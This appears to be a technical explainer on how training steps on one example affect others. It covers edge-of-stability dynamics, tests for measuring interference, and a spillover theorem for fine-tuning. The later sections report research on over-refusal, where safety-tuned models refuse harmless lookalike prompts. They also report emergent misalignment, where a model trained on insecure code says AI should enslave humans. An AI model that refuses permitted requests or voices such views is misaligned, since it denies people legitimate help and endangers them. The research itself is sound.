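A single step of size 2η on the average of the two losses gives every term except the last, which arises because the second gradient is computed after the first step has changed the parameters.

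For A and C, taking the steps one after the other gives a very different result from taking a single step on their average. With η = 0.5, the step on A already brings the loss on C to zero, so the step on C that follows changes nothing. The single step of size 1 on their average adds together two updates that point in nearly the same direction, and it leaves the loss on C at 3.125. If the step on C comes first, the loss on C ends at 1.125, because C's curvature is high enough for its own step to overshoot.

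For the conflicting pair, however, the averaged step leaves the loss on A at 0.5 and lowers the loss on B to 0.125. Training on A and then B lowers the loss on B to zero but leaves the loss on A at 0.78, higher than before training. The step on A increases the error on B, so the step on B is larger and more than reverses the gain on A. Training in the opposite order leaves both losses at 0.28.

If the order is random, the extra term averages ½η²(Hⱼgᵢ + Hᵢgⱼ), which is ½η² times the gradient of the inner product gᵢ · gⱼ with respect to the weights. Taking the examples in turn therefore adds, on average, a slight push towards weights that make this inner product larger.

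Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation*, worked this out for a sequence of B small steps that alternate between two families of losses. The question came from reinforcement learning, where one loss makes good answers more likely and the other makes bad answers less likely. Programs for GRPO-style training usually accumulate both gradients before changing the weights. With the total step held fixed, Yu found that separate updates add a term

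(η²/4B) ∇E[∇L⁻ · ∇L⁺],

where L⁺ and L⁻ are losses from the two families and E is the average over random pairings. The push towards agreement shrinks as 1/B, so it is negligible for long sequences and largest for very short ones.

The derivation covers only plain gradient descent. For Adam, Yu offers limited evidence for a general rule: one plotted comparison from fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct on correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with a batch size of 8. Even in theory, the push is a second-order effect, so at a small learning rate it is weak compared with the first-order harm from conflicting gradients and may not remove a conflict before that harm occurs.

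### When balanced examples swing against each other

The second-order term becomes as important as the first when the step size η approaches a stability limit. Along a direction where the loss has curvature λ, a plain gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is between 1 and 2, each step lands on the other side of the minimum but closer to it. If ηλ is above 2, each step lands farther away, so the stability limit on curvature is 2/η.

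In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that when a neural network trains on the whole training set at every step, the largest curvature tends to rise to about this limit, 2/η, and then hover there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss goes up on some steps but keeps falling over longer stretches.

Two examples with opposite targets show what can happen to individual losses there. Suppose both have the same input feature, of size k, and their targets are 1 and −1. With a single weight w, their losses are ½(kw − 1)² and ½(kw + 1)². The average loss has curvature k² and is lowest at w = 0, where each loss is 0.5.

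With η = 0.1 and k = 4, each step on the average loss multiplies w by −0.6, so the swings die away. If the network amplifies the feature until k = 5, the factor becomes −1.5 and the swings grow. Starting from w = 0.02, two steps give:

| | First example | Second example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.505 |
| After one step | 0.661 | 0.361 | 0.511 |
| After two steps | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.525 |

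The average loss hardly moves while the separate losses swing widely. The gradients conflict, so any change in w lowers one example's loss and raises the other's. But the growing swings beyond 0.5 come from overshooting, because a short step would bring both losses back towards 0.5 and no further.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found such pairs in real networks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using every image at each step, and tracked the loss on each image. The images whose losses had just risen or fallen the most formed recognizable groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky.

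Early in training, the network had learned to associate sky with planes. One step strengthened this association and the next weakened it, so the losses on the two groups moved in opposite directions. These swings grew as training made the loss more sharply curved. The groups were a small part of the data, so the average loss changed little at first, but eventually it spiked too. Rosenfeld and Risteski's earlier preprint (2023) gives an example from text, where a colon may be followed by "the" or a new line. Making one continuation more likely makes the other less likely.

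These outliers had the largest swings, but the loss rose on about half of the training images at each step. The pairs also appeared when each step used only 128 images, though they did not alternate on every step or always move in opposite directions.

Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the groups by eye, and they conjecture that opposing signals cause the edge of stability. One test supports part of their account. They fed the network an artificial image, a plain sky-coloured block, during training, and the predicted class swung back and forth between "plane" and the other classes, as they had expected.

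They also found that the swings may have a benefit. With a very small learning rate, a network's response to features such as sky kept growing. With an ordinary learning rate, the response slowly declined after the network reached the edge of stability. The group of examples that a shortcut hurts has the larger gradient, so the swings may push the network to rely less on the shortcut.

Adam and momentum damp these swings. In a small network, plain gradient descent bounced between the sides of the valley, momentum reduced the jumps somewhat, and Adam moved smoothly along one side. The running average of gradients explains part of this. If the gradient along some direction flips sign at every step, its average settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its size, where β is the weight on the previous average. With β = 0.9 this is 1/19, so the step is 19 times shorter than it would be for a constant gradient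 of the same size.

The same factor appears in the stability limit that Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. For Adam with weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero with strength γ, the limit is

(2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β),

with the curvature measured after Adam's rescaling. Momentum can thus keep a run stable at a step size that would make plain gradient descent diverge. It gives no such protection against a conflict that pushes the same way at every step.

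A smaller step doesn't help every example. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge of stability. They then split the run into two branches, keeping the learning rate in one and halving it in the other. They compared the branches at equal values of the learning rate times the number of steps, so that the branch with the lower rate wasn't simply trained less.

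With a squared loss, typical images and images near the class boundary improved faster in the branch with the halved learning rate. Mislabelled images and images artificially shifted away from the other class improved faster at the original rate. Shifting the same images by the same distance in random directions largely removed the original rate's advantage, so it wasn't enough for images to be unusual; their gradients had to point the same way along the direction of highest curvature.

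With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, only the mislabelled images benefited from the larger step. The correctly labelled outliers no longer benefited because their gradients shrank as the network became confident about them. The task had two classes and artificial outliers, and the effect weakened with more classes. But the experiment tested step size directly, from identical starting weights, and showed that halving the step can shift harm from some examples to others.

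### Language models near the stability limit

Cai and colleagues looked for the edge of stability at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pre-training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They approximated the loss near each checkpoint with a quadratic, compensated for negative curvature, and simulated training at different learning rates. In a typical case, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the real run was close to the limit of stability.

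Training often ran near the learning-rate limit, but not always. A large enough cut in the learning rate took training away from the limit for the rest of the run. After smaller cuts, curvature could rise until training was near the limit again. When the peak learning rate was well above the best range, the estimated limit fell to about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

Cai and colleagues also found that small batches kept training away from the limit. Meterez and colleagues varied both batch size and learning rate in their simulations and found instead that small-batch training runs at a different limit, set by noise. Curvature varies from batch to batch, so a step that is small enough for the average curvature can still overshoot on an unusually sharp batch. The disagreement is unresolved because the two groups approximated the curvature differently and Meterez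 and colleagues removed the most extreme 1% of sequences.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes a related result for plain gradient descent with small batches. Andreyev and Beneventano found that the curvature of a batch's loss along the batch's own gradient settles, on average, at 2/η. In the quadratic model, the two terms of the expansion then cancel, since −η‖g‖² + ½η²(2/η)‖g‖² = 0. A typical step would therefore produce almost no immediate drop in loss, even on its own batch.

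Overshooting may not cause most of the harm to individual tokens in language models. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* found that straight-line predictions closely matched the actual changes in token losses, which suggests that when a token's loss rose, it was usually increasing from the start of the update. The stability limit concerns the direction of highest curvature, and an update may move only a little in that direction.

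However, some of this first-order harm is short-lived. The same paper found that gains and losses cancelled less when measured over more steps, which suggests that later steps often reverse one step's effect on a token.

Fine-tuning usually starts after the learning rate has fallen a long way, and curvature tends to rise as the rate falls. Kalra and colleagues tracked the curvature along the update in public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The curvature dropped sharply early on, then rose through the rest of pre-training and through a second stage of training on selected data. A learning rate that would have been safe early in pre-training may therefore be too high for fine-tuning the finished model.

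They also measured overshooting between two kinds of data directly. Their relative critical learning rate is the shortest step, along an update computed from one loss, that raises another loss. In the quadratic model it is 2(u · g)/(uᵀHu), where u is the update and g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss that might rise. If u and g conflict, the rate is zero by definition. If it is positive, a short enough step does not raise the average loss, although the gradients of individual texts may still conflict with u.

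Kalra and colleagues computed updates to the OLMo-2 7B checkpoint from the end of pre-training, before the second stage, using mixtures of mathematics and general web text from the pre-training data. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical step for the web text was about a tenth as long as for the other evaluations. Adding web text lengthened it, and at about 70% web text the critical steps for the different evaluations were nearly equal. That mixture allowed the longest step that raised none of the losses. It is close to the 60% web text that gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge in their actual training runs.

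Lower curvature before fine-tuning raises the step size at which overshooting begins, so it should also allow longer steps. Consistent with this, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models forgot less for a given amount of new learning when they were pre-trained with methods that favour low curvature, including larger learning rates and a shorter final decay.

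## Measuring interference in a real model

We can measure how training on example i affects example j in two ways. In the direct test, we take a trial step on i and check the loss on j. In the gradient test, we predict the result from the two examples' gradients.

### The direct test

1. Turn off dropout and any other randomness, and record the loss on i and on j.
2. Save the weights and the optimizer's running averages.
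3. Compute the gradient of the loss on i alone and take one step, with the optimizer and learning rate of the real run.
4. Record both losses again. A rise in the loss on j is interference, and dividing it by the fall in the loss on i gives the harm-to-progress ratio.
5. Restore the weights and the running averages.

*D3* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of one training batch on another this way, using a trial step of plain gradient descent.

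Testing one pair takes a training step, a few evaluations and memory for a second copy of the weights. A full table for N examples takes N trial steps and about N² evaluations, or a million evaluations for 1,000 examples. To measure many pairs at once, *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates updates on batches and estimates each pair's influence from the slopes of the loss changes.

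Rounding can make the result wrong. Many programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Adding 0.00001 to such a weight leaves it unchanged, so the test needs 32-bit weights for both the step and the evaluations. As a check, a step of size zero should leave every loss exactly unchanged.

Momentum also causes error, because the step includes gradients from earlier batches. One can isolate i's effect by taking the step twice from the same saved state, once with i's gradient and once with a gradient of zero, and subtracting the second loss change from the first. The difference measures only the effect of i's gradient on that step, not on later ones.

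### Halving the step

A single direct test shows that the loss on j rose but not why. Repeating it from the same weights at η, η/2 and η/4 separates first-order harm from overshoot harm. In the three-example model, where B's gradient conflicts with A's and C's agrees, a step on A gives:

| Step size | Change in loss on B | Change ÷ η | Change in loss on C | Change ÷ η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1.92 | +1.6 | +0.48 | +0.4 |
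| 0.6 | +0.78 | +1.3 | −0.48 | −0.8 |
| 0.3 | +0.345 | +1.15 | −0.42 | −1.4 |

As the step size η shrinks, the increase in B's loss shrinks roughly in proportion, and the update begins to lower C's loss instead of raising it. The loss changes divided by η approach +1 for B and −2 for C, which are the negatives of the inner products.

Two halvings may not be enough to reach the benefit. Starting from η = 4, the loss on C would rise by 24, then by 4, then by 0. The ratio between successive rises still identifies the cause, as long as the loss is close to quadratic over the step:

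| Rise at η divided by rise at η/2 | Cause |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Conflict, partly offset by downward curvature |
| About 2 | Conflict, with little curvature |
| Between 2 and 4 | Conflict, made worse by upward curvature |
| About 4 | Curvature alone, with gradients at right angles |
| Above 4 | Overshoot, although the gradients agree |

If Δ(η) is the change in loss, the first two measurements also give its slope at zero, (4Δ(η/2) − Δ(η))/η. For C this is (−1.92 − 0.48)/1.2 = −2, which is exact because the model is quadratic. In a real network, if the measurement at η/4 is far from the value calculated from the first two, either the steps are too long for a quadratic approximation or rounding error is too large relative to the smallest change.

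With Adam, one can compute the update once and apply it at 1, ½ and ¼ of its size. If the increase in j's loss shrinks in proportion to the step, the update's direction raises j's loss, but i's own gradient may not conflict with j's. The gradient test shows whether it does.

### The gradient test

1. Run example i through the model by itself, compute the gradient of its loss, and copy it before the program clears it or adds another to it.
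2. Do the same for j at the same weights.
3. Multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Multiply the sum by −η to predict the change in the loss on j after a plain gradient step on i.

For another optimizer, step 3 uses the update u that the optimizer would apply instead of i's gradient. Comparing the two results shows whether the optimizer changed the sign.

This test needs one backward pass per example, so 1,000 passes cover every pair among 1,000 examples. The difficulty is memory. In 32-bit numbers, each gradient of a model with a billion weights takes 4 GB, so 1,000 of them take 4 TB. Treating every token as an example is harder still. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* estimates that computing separate token gradients is about 1,000 times as demanding as an ordinary backward pass.

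When the update is already known, the method in the same paper needs only forward passes. It evaluates the model at several points along the update and records every token's loss at each point. The slope of a token's loss curve at the starting point is the inner product of that loss's gradient with the direction of the update. The curves also show where each loss starts to bend.

The inner product of two gradients is the same in both directions, but a step on example i may harm example j more than a step on j harms i. Xu and colleagues show that for plain gradient descent this difference comes from curvature, because the effect of a step on one example depends on the curvature of the other example's loss. Adam can cause a difference even when the steps are tiny, so one-sided harm under Adam doesn't prove overshooting.

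Xu and colleagues add a curvature estimate to the gradient test. To save memory, they use only the diagonal of the Hessian and summarize each batch's curvature as one number, measured along that batch's own gradient. But overshooting depends on the curvature along the other batch's gradient, which may be very different. In the three-example model, for example, the curvature of C's loss is 5 along its own gradient and zero at right angles to it. For a few important pairs, the halving test is safer.

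### Shrinking the gradients

**Adapter weights only.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) uses settings for Llama3.1-8B that give the adapters roughly 40 million weights, so a gradient takes about 160 MB instead of 32 GB. Measuring only the adapter gradients loses nothing if the run trains only the adapters, because the frozen weights don't change, but it can miss conflict in other weights if the run trains the whole model.

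Adapters also give misleading results before training starts. Each adapter is the product of two matrices, one of which starts at zero, which makes the other's gradient zero. Sadrieh and Štefánik found opposite gradient signs on 38% of the adapter weights at step 0 but on 67% about 1,000 steps later. They left the step 0 measurement out of their averages.

**Last layer only.** For a single predicted token, the gradients of the output layer have the inner product (rᵢ · rⱼ)(hᵢ · hⱼ), where r is the residual and h is the layer's input. This is the linear classifier's formula with h in place of the raw features. Computing it requires no backward pass, and for answers of several tokens it becomes a sum over pairs of tokens. But the inner product for the whole model is a sum over all layers. If the last layer contributes +0.2 and the others −0.5, the total is −0.3, so a small step on one example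 raises the loss on the other even though the last layer alone predicts a decrease.

**Random projection** multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which shortens each one to k numbers while roughly preserving their inner products. Xu and colleagues do this with a Gaussian matrix. For two gradients nearly at right angles, the error in the estimated cosine is typically about 1/√k. With k = 8,192, the error is about 0.011, which is small enough to detect a cosine of −0.3 but too large to determine the sign of the −0.002 cosine measured between code and biomedical text. Projection saves storage, but the program still has to compute each full gradient first. Projection also mixes the gradient entries for different weights, so it can't show in which layers or weights the gradients conflict.

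Averaging examples into batches before comparing them saves memory, but it can hide a conflict between two individual examples. A random sample of pairs can miss the few that interfere most.

### Cosine or raw inner product

The cosine and the raw inner product always have the same sign, but they can rank examples differently. Suppose j's gradient has length 1. A training example with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of −0.1 to j has an inner product of −1. Another with length 0.1 and a cosine of −0.9 has an inner product of −0.09. The second example's gradient points more directly against j's, but a plain gradient step on the first raises j's loss about eleven times as much.

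The raw inner product is therefore the right choice for predicting the size of the next step's effect. The cosine is better for comparing layers, models or stages of training, where gradients differ in length for many other reasons. A few long gradients can dominate an average of raw inner products, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* notes that mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients. Ranking by raw inner product may therefore put labelling errors at the top, which is more useful for cleaning data than for finding genuine conflicts between tasks.

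If the loss sums token losses instead of averaging them, a long answer tends to have a larger gradient, so the test should use the same convention as the training run.

### Whole-model agreement and conflict at single weights

The cosine and the inner product each combine all the weights into one number. Another approach is to count the weights at which the gradients have opposite signs. Sadrieh and Štefánik used both approaches while fine-tuning two Llama models on 48 datasets, with several differently worded prompts, called templates, for each example. They put all the templates of an example in the same batch. Every 1,000 steps, they computed one gradient per template, averaged over several examples, and compared these gradients.

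| Average over training | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between templates | 0.543 | 0.549 |
| Lowest cosine | 0.294 | 0.286 |
| Weights with opposite signs | 57% | 64% |
| Gradient length cancelled by averaging | 20% | 18% |

The figures for the larger model cover only its adapter weights. Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, defines a weight as conflicted if the gradients from even two templates have opposite signs for it, so the share of conflicted weights grows with the number of templates. The thesis defines the cancelled share as 1 − ‖ḡ‖/m, where ḡ is the mean of the template gradients and m is their average length.

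Sign conflict on more than half of the weights is likely even when the gradients have a cosine of about 0.5. The datasets had five or six templates on average. If five gradients have entries that follow a bell curve and every pair has a cosine of 0.5, they disagree in sign on two-thirds of the weights, compared with 94% if they are at right angles. Averaging five gradients of equal length with cosines of 0.54 cancels about 20% of the length, compared with 55% at right angles. The sign counts and the cancellation therefore add little evidence of conflict beyond the cosine.

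Sadrieh and Štefánik nevertheless blame these opposing signs for the weaker results of batches that contain every template. On Llama3.2-1B, training with such batches gave an average test score of 0.524, against 0.534 for batches with one template each, but a higher score on the worst template, at 0.379 against 0.363. Batches with every template also contain fewer distinct examples, which alone could explain the lower average.

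Signs at single weights matter more under Adam because it rescales updates. The thesis also reports that discarding the minority sign at each weight roughly halved how much scores on the same example varied between templates. This benefit appeared in the two small models with full fine-tuning but not in the larger ones with adapters.

Measuring each layer separately is more informative. In Llama3.1-8B, the mean cosine in the attention layers rose from 0.35 in the first block to 0.60 in the last, while the share of weights with opposite signs fell from 81% to 57%. Llama3.2-1B showed the same trend, with cosines rising from 0.48 to 0.63. Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that early layers depend more on the exact wording of the prompt. Testing only the last layers would probably make the templates look more compatible than they are. Individual modules can also conflict when the whole-model cosine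 is near zero, as happens in reinforcement learning on many prompts.

### Zero-sum learning in pretraining

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* measures interference between single tokens during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. The 2025 study trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters, each for 262,144 steps on batches of half a million tokens. It saved the models at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and measured each saved model's loss on every token of a held-out set of web text.

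On logarithmic axes, each loss curve consists of two nearly straight lines. The loss fell quickly until roughly step 4,600 to 6,000, then much more slowly. From this bend to the end of training, it fell from 4.05 to 3.88 in the smallest model and from 3.16 to 2.80 in the largest. After the bend, doubling the number of steps lowered the loss by about 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest.

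The slowdown could mean that each token's loss was changing less, or that gains and losses were cancelling. If M is the average size of the token changes, ignoring sign, and D is the destructive interference defined earlier, the change in the average loss has size

|ΔL| = M(1 − D).

The rise in D from 0.5 to 0.95 described earlier happened near the bend and had a much larger effect than the fall in M, so most of the slowdown came from cancellation. The paper calls this state zero-sum learning because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

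D began to rise sharply just before the bend and then levelled off near its maximum. Opposition between the gradients, measured with the same formula, was already high at the start and peaked at the bend. The paper mostly used a stand-in for the true token gradients that needed less compute. The true gradients, computed for models of up to 144 million parameters, followed the same pattern but were even more opposed.

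The direction of the update also affects how each loss changes, so opposed gradients don't always produce opposed loss changes, and gradients that agree sometimes do. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a positive inner product of 6, but a weight change of (−0.1, 0.1) lowers the first loss by about 0.2 and raises the second by the same amount. The paper therefore separated the effect of opposed gradients from that of the update's direction. Opposed gradients accounted for most of the cancellation.

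A separate set of runs with different optimizers gives further evidence that cancellation and the slowdown are linked. The bend came at about step 5,650 with AdamW, a common version of Adam, but at about step 1,570 with Muon, a newer optimizer. Cancellation also rose earlier with Muon. With a third optimizer, AdEMAMix, the slowdown came at about the same step as with AdamW, but afterwards there was less cancellation and progress was faster.

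The causal claim is still hard to settle because the gradients must add up to zero at any minimum of the average loss, whatever the data. Growing opposition could therefore be partly a sign that the model is running out of easy improvements, and not a separate cause of the slowdown.

The result also depends on which tokens are measured and on the interval between measurements. The main figures compare each step t with step 2t. When measured over a single step instead, cancellation on held-out tokens came close to its maximum well before the bend, while cancellation on the training batch's tokens rose until the bend and then fell. Anyone measuring interference in fine-tuning should therefore test both the current batch and held-out examples, and report how many steps separate the two evaluations. The formulas apply equally well to fine-tuning, but the numerical results may not carry over to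 a short run that starts from a trained model and uses a small dataset.

### How long a measurement stays valid

Both tests describe the model at its current weights. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate how samples of code, mathematics and general tasks affected one another's loss (*Boosting Multi-Domain Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models through Evolving Interactions between Samples*). They found that these interactions changed during fine-tuning, so whether two samples conflict can't be predicted from their content alone.

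Yang's summary of that work, *EVIC*, describes pairs of samples whose effect changed from harmful to helpful. The estimates used Adam's gradients. In some pairs, one sample helped the other but was harmed by it in return. Samples from the same domain sometimes conflicted, and samples from different domains sometimes helped each other, so a label such as "code" or "mathematics" is a poor substitute for measuring the samples themselves.

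The training method built on these measurements, also called EVIC, repeatedly selects the samples that currently help the dataset as a whole. When it selected samples only once, the average score fell from 37.4 to 33.1 for Mistral-7B and from 44.3 to 43.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Outdated measurements may explain part of the drop, but selecting only once also permanently excludes some samples. With repeated selection, the method had trained on about 90% of the samples after two rounds and more than 96% after three.

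Averages can stay steady while individual pairs change. In Llama3.2-1B, the mean cosine between templates stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 for 6,000 steps, but particular examples may still have switched from helping to harming each other. Tests meant to explain a sudden rise in the loss on one example should start from the last checkpoint before the rise, with the optimizer state saved at that point.

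## Supervised fine-tuning and behaviour outside the training set

The direct test and the gradient test cover only the examples someone chooses to check, but users will ask a fine-tuned model many other questions. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, even a small fine-tune must change a model's outputs on inputs outside the training set.

In the three-example model, training on A alone, with input (1, 0) and target 1, moves the weights from zero to (1, 0). The prediction for B, with input (1, 1), rises from 0 to 1, and the prediction for C, with input (2, 1), rises from 0 to 2. These predictions necessarily change under gradient descent because A's gradient changes only the first weight, which B and C also use.

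### The spillover theorem

The theorem uses three definitions. The first is the fine-tuning tangent space, the set of all weight changes you can get by adding multiples of the output gradients on the fine-tuning examples. The gradient of the loss is always such a sum, so the first step of gradient descent lies in this space. When A is the only fine-tuning example, the output's gradient is the input (1, 0), so the space is the line through the origin and (1, 0).

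The population tangent kernel K measures how strongly a weight change affects the model's outputs on the evaluation population, which consists of inputs whose outputs should stay the same. K is the average of JₓᵀJₓ over that population, where Jₓ is the gradient of the output on input x, written as a row. It has one row and one column per weight, whereas the tangent kernel described earlier compares inputs. For a small weight change Δ, the mean squared change in the outputs is approximately ΔᵀKΔ.

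The tangent-space overlap, γ, is defined so that γ² is the smallest value of vᵀKv over unit vectors v in the fine-tuning tangent space. If γ is above zero, every direction in which fine-tuning starts to move the weights has some effect on the evaluation population.

Spillover, S, is half the mean squared change in the outputs on that population. If the population consists of B and C, γ² is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5, and training on A causes a spillover of 1.25.

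The proof for a linear model with one output takes five steps. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the fine-tuning inputs, and let r be the list of starting errors, each a prediction minus its target.

1. To fit every example, the weight change must satisfy JΔ = −r.
2. Every gradient step is a combination of the rows of J, so Δ stays in the fine-tuning tangent space.
3. Let σ be the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. Since JΔ is as long as r, the length of Δ is at least ‖r‖/σ.
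4. Since Δ lies in the tangent space, ΔᵀKΔ is at least γ²‖Δ‖².
5. Therefore S = ½ΔᵀKΔ ≥ ½(γ‖r‖/σ)².

For A alone, ‖r‖ and σ are both 1, so the bound is 1.25, exactly the spillover that occurs. (The published derivation of the linear case leaves out the ½, which doesn't affect the argument.)

The general theorem covers non-linear models and has the same form:

S ≥ c(γ‖r‖/σ)²,

where c is a fixed constant and J now holds the output gradients at the starting weights. Two things complicate the proof. The tangent space turns as the weights move, and the outputs no longer follow straight lines. Both errors shrink with the square of ‖r‖, while the main change in the outputs shrinks only in proportion to ‖r‖. For a small enough correction, the main change therefore dominates.

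The theorem requires gradient descent with a small enough step, output gradients that change smoothly, and fine-tuning examples whose output gradients are independent. Training must also end with a perfect fit. Theorists call this regime lazy training because the weights move so little that the gradients barely change.

### Why staying close to the original weights doesn't help

Small learning rates and penalties on weight movement are common ways to protect a model's existing behaviour. A smaller learning rate doesn't change the bound, which depends on the size of the correction and the directions available to make it. In the linear case, gradient descent already finds the smallest weight change that fits the new examples, so a penalty can reduce it further only by making the model fit those examples less closely.

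A larger weight change may even cause less spillover. Moving the weights to (1, −1.5) also fits A, and it changes the predictions for B and C by only −0.5 and +0.5. The weights move 1.8 times as far as before, but the spillover is 0.125, a tenth of its earlier value. Training on A alone can't reach these weights, because the gradient of A's loss with respect to the second weight is always zero.

Spillover thus resembles first-order harm in that a smaller step doesn't prevent it. But the theorem guarantees only that outputs change, not that they get worse. When the model fits A, the loss on B has risen, but the loss on C has returned to its starting value, although C's prediction moved twice as far as B's. If C's target had been 2, the same spillover would have reduced its loss to zero.

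### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested a linear model, a two-layer network and a network with one attention layer, which language models use to combine information from different positions. They trained each model on 5,000 examples from two artificial populations. Then they changed the labels of 8 to 100 examples from one population, fine-tuned the models on these examples, and measured how much their outputs changed on the other population.

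In one set of experiments, each population's inputs lay near its own six-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces shared from zero to six directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the mean squared change in the linear model's outputs rose from about 0.003 with no shared directions to 0.156 with all six, and the attention model's rose from 0.006 to 0.149. The tangent-space overlap, computed from the models' gradients, also rose with the number of shared directions.

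Another set tested whether distance from the fine-tuning inputs protects an input from spillover. Both populations had the same centre, but the evaluation inputs were more widely spread. Spillover grew as they moved further away. This is partly expected, since doubling an input to a linear model also doubles the change in its prediction, but it rules out distance as a safeguard. In the three-example model, the input (1, 100) is very far from A, yet its prediction changes as much as B's. The prediction for (0, 0.1), which is much closer to A, doesn't change.

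In the attention model, a penalty that pulled the weights towards their starting values substantially reduced how far they moved, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. These runs used 50 steps of Adam, whereas the theorem assumes gradient descent until the model fits, so they support the mechanism more than the exact bound.

### The theorem and large language models

The theorem assumes a squared loss, but language models normally train with cross-entropy, whose errors never reach exactly zero. The analysis also becomes weaker as the training set grows, because γ depends on the least harmful direction in the tangent space and every new example can add a less harmful one. Suppose training includes A and an example with input (0, 1), while the evaluation inputs are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Changing the second weight doesn't affect the predictions for the evaluation inputs, so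 γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though fitting A still changes both predictions.

Even a modest dataset can break the conditions for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has 150,000 outputs at each position, so 6,000 answers of 100 tokens each give 90 billion outputs. The gradients of that many outputs can't all be independent in a model with 32 billion weights. Awasthi and colleagues offer their result as a plausible explanation of surprising behaviour in language models and call for a more detailed study of real fine-tuning.

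### Refusing harmless prompts

Safety training often pairs harmful prompts with refusals. A model should learn to refuse "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" but still answer "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" After this training, the model often refuses the harmless question too, a problem called over-refusal.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to over 90% of harmful test prompts, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20%. The smallest model's probability of refusing ordinary prompts, such as one about how hurricanes form, reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training.

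Their explanation applies Ren and Sutherland's decomposition to the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. Suppose the first token can only begin a refusal or a helpful answer, and the model gives refusal a probability of 0.1 on both a harmful and a harmless prompt. The residual is (−0.9, 0.9) on the harmful prompt, where the model should refuse, and (0.1, −0.1) on the harmless one, where it should help. The inner product of the two residuals is −0.18. If the network treats the two prompts as similar, their gradients conflict, and a small step towards refusing the harmful prompt raises the loss on the harmless one. The conflict grows as the model becomes more likely to refuse both prompts, with the inner product reaching −0.5 at a refusal probability of 0.5.

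Lu and colleagues measured the tangent kernel between 25 harmful prompts and 25 harmless lookalikes. It was large and stayed fairly constant throughout safety training. They recorded only its size, not its sign, but refusal rose on both kinds of prompt together, as it would if the gradients conflicted.

The obvious remedy is to add harmless lookalikes with helpful answers to the training data, so that their gradients oppose the spread of refusal. Lu and colleagues compared this with contrastive refinement, a stage before ordinary safety training. It trains the model to give harmful and harmless lookalike prompts different activations at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen. The table gives the average share of harmless lookalikes that each model answered on four test sets, with the share of safe responses to harmful prompts in brackets.

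| Model | Safety training only | Lookalikes added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% (72%) | 78% (77%) | 88% (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% (95%) | 78% (95%) | 88% (94%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% (93%) | 82% (91%) | 92% (91%) |

These averages leave out a fifth test set, XSTest, because both remedies used its harmless prompts in training.

The contrastive stage also weakened the measured link between the two kinds of prompt. The accompanying proof shows only that separating the activations lowers an upper limit on the link, so the measurement is important evidence. An existing method that edits activations while the model answers did equally well on Qwen2.5-7B, but an AI judge rated its responses much lower. Contrastive refinement reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 56% to 51% on one set of science questions and from 45% to 39% on another.

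Over-refusal is therefore a fairly clear case of first-order harm, although Lu and colleagues didn't test whether smaller steps would reduce it. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse less often, as some preference training does.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change answers to questions unlike the training data. In one case that Awasthi and colleagues cite, training a model to use archaic bird names gave it a broader 19th-century persona, which changed its answers on subjects unrelated to birds. The researchers who found this effect called it "weird generalization".

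A more worrying example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1.

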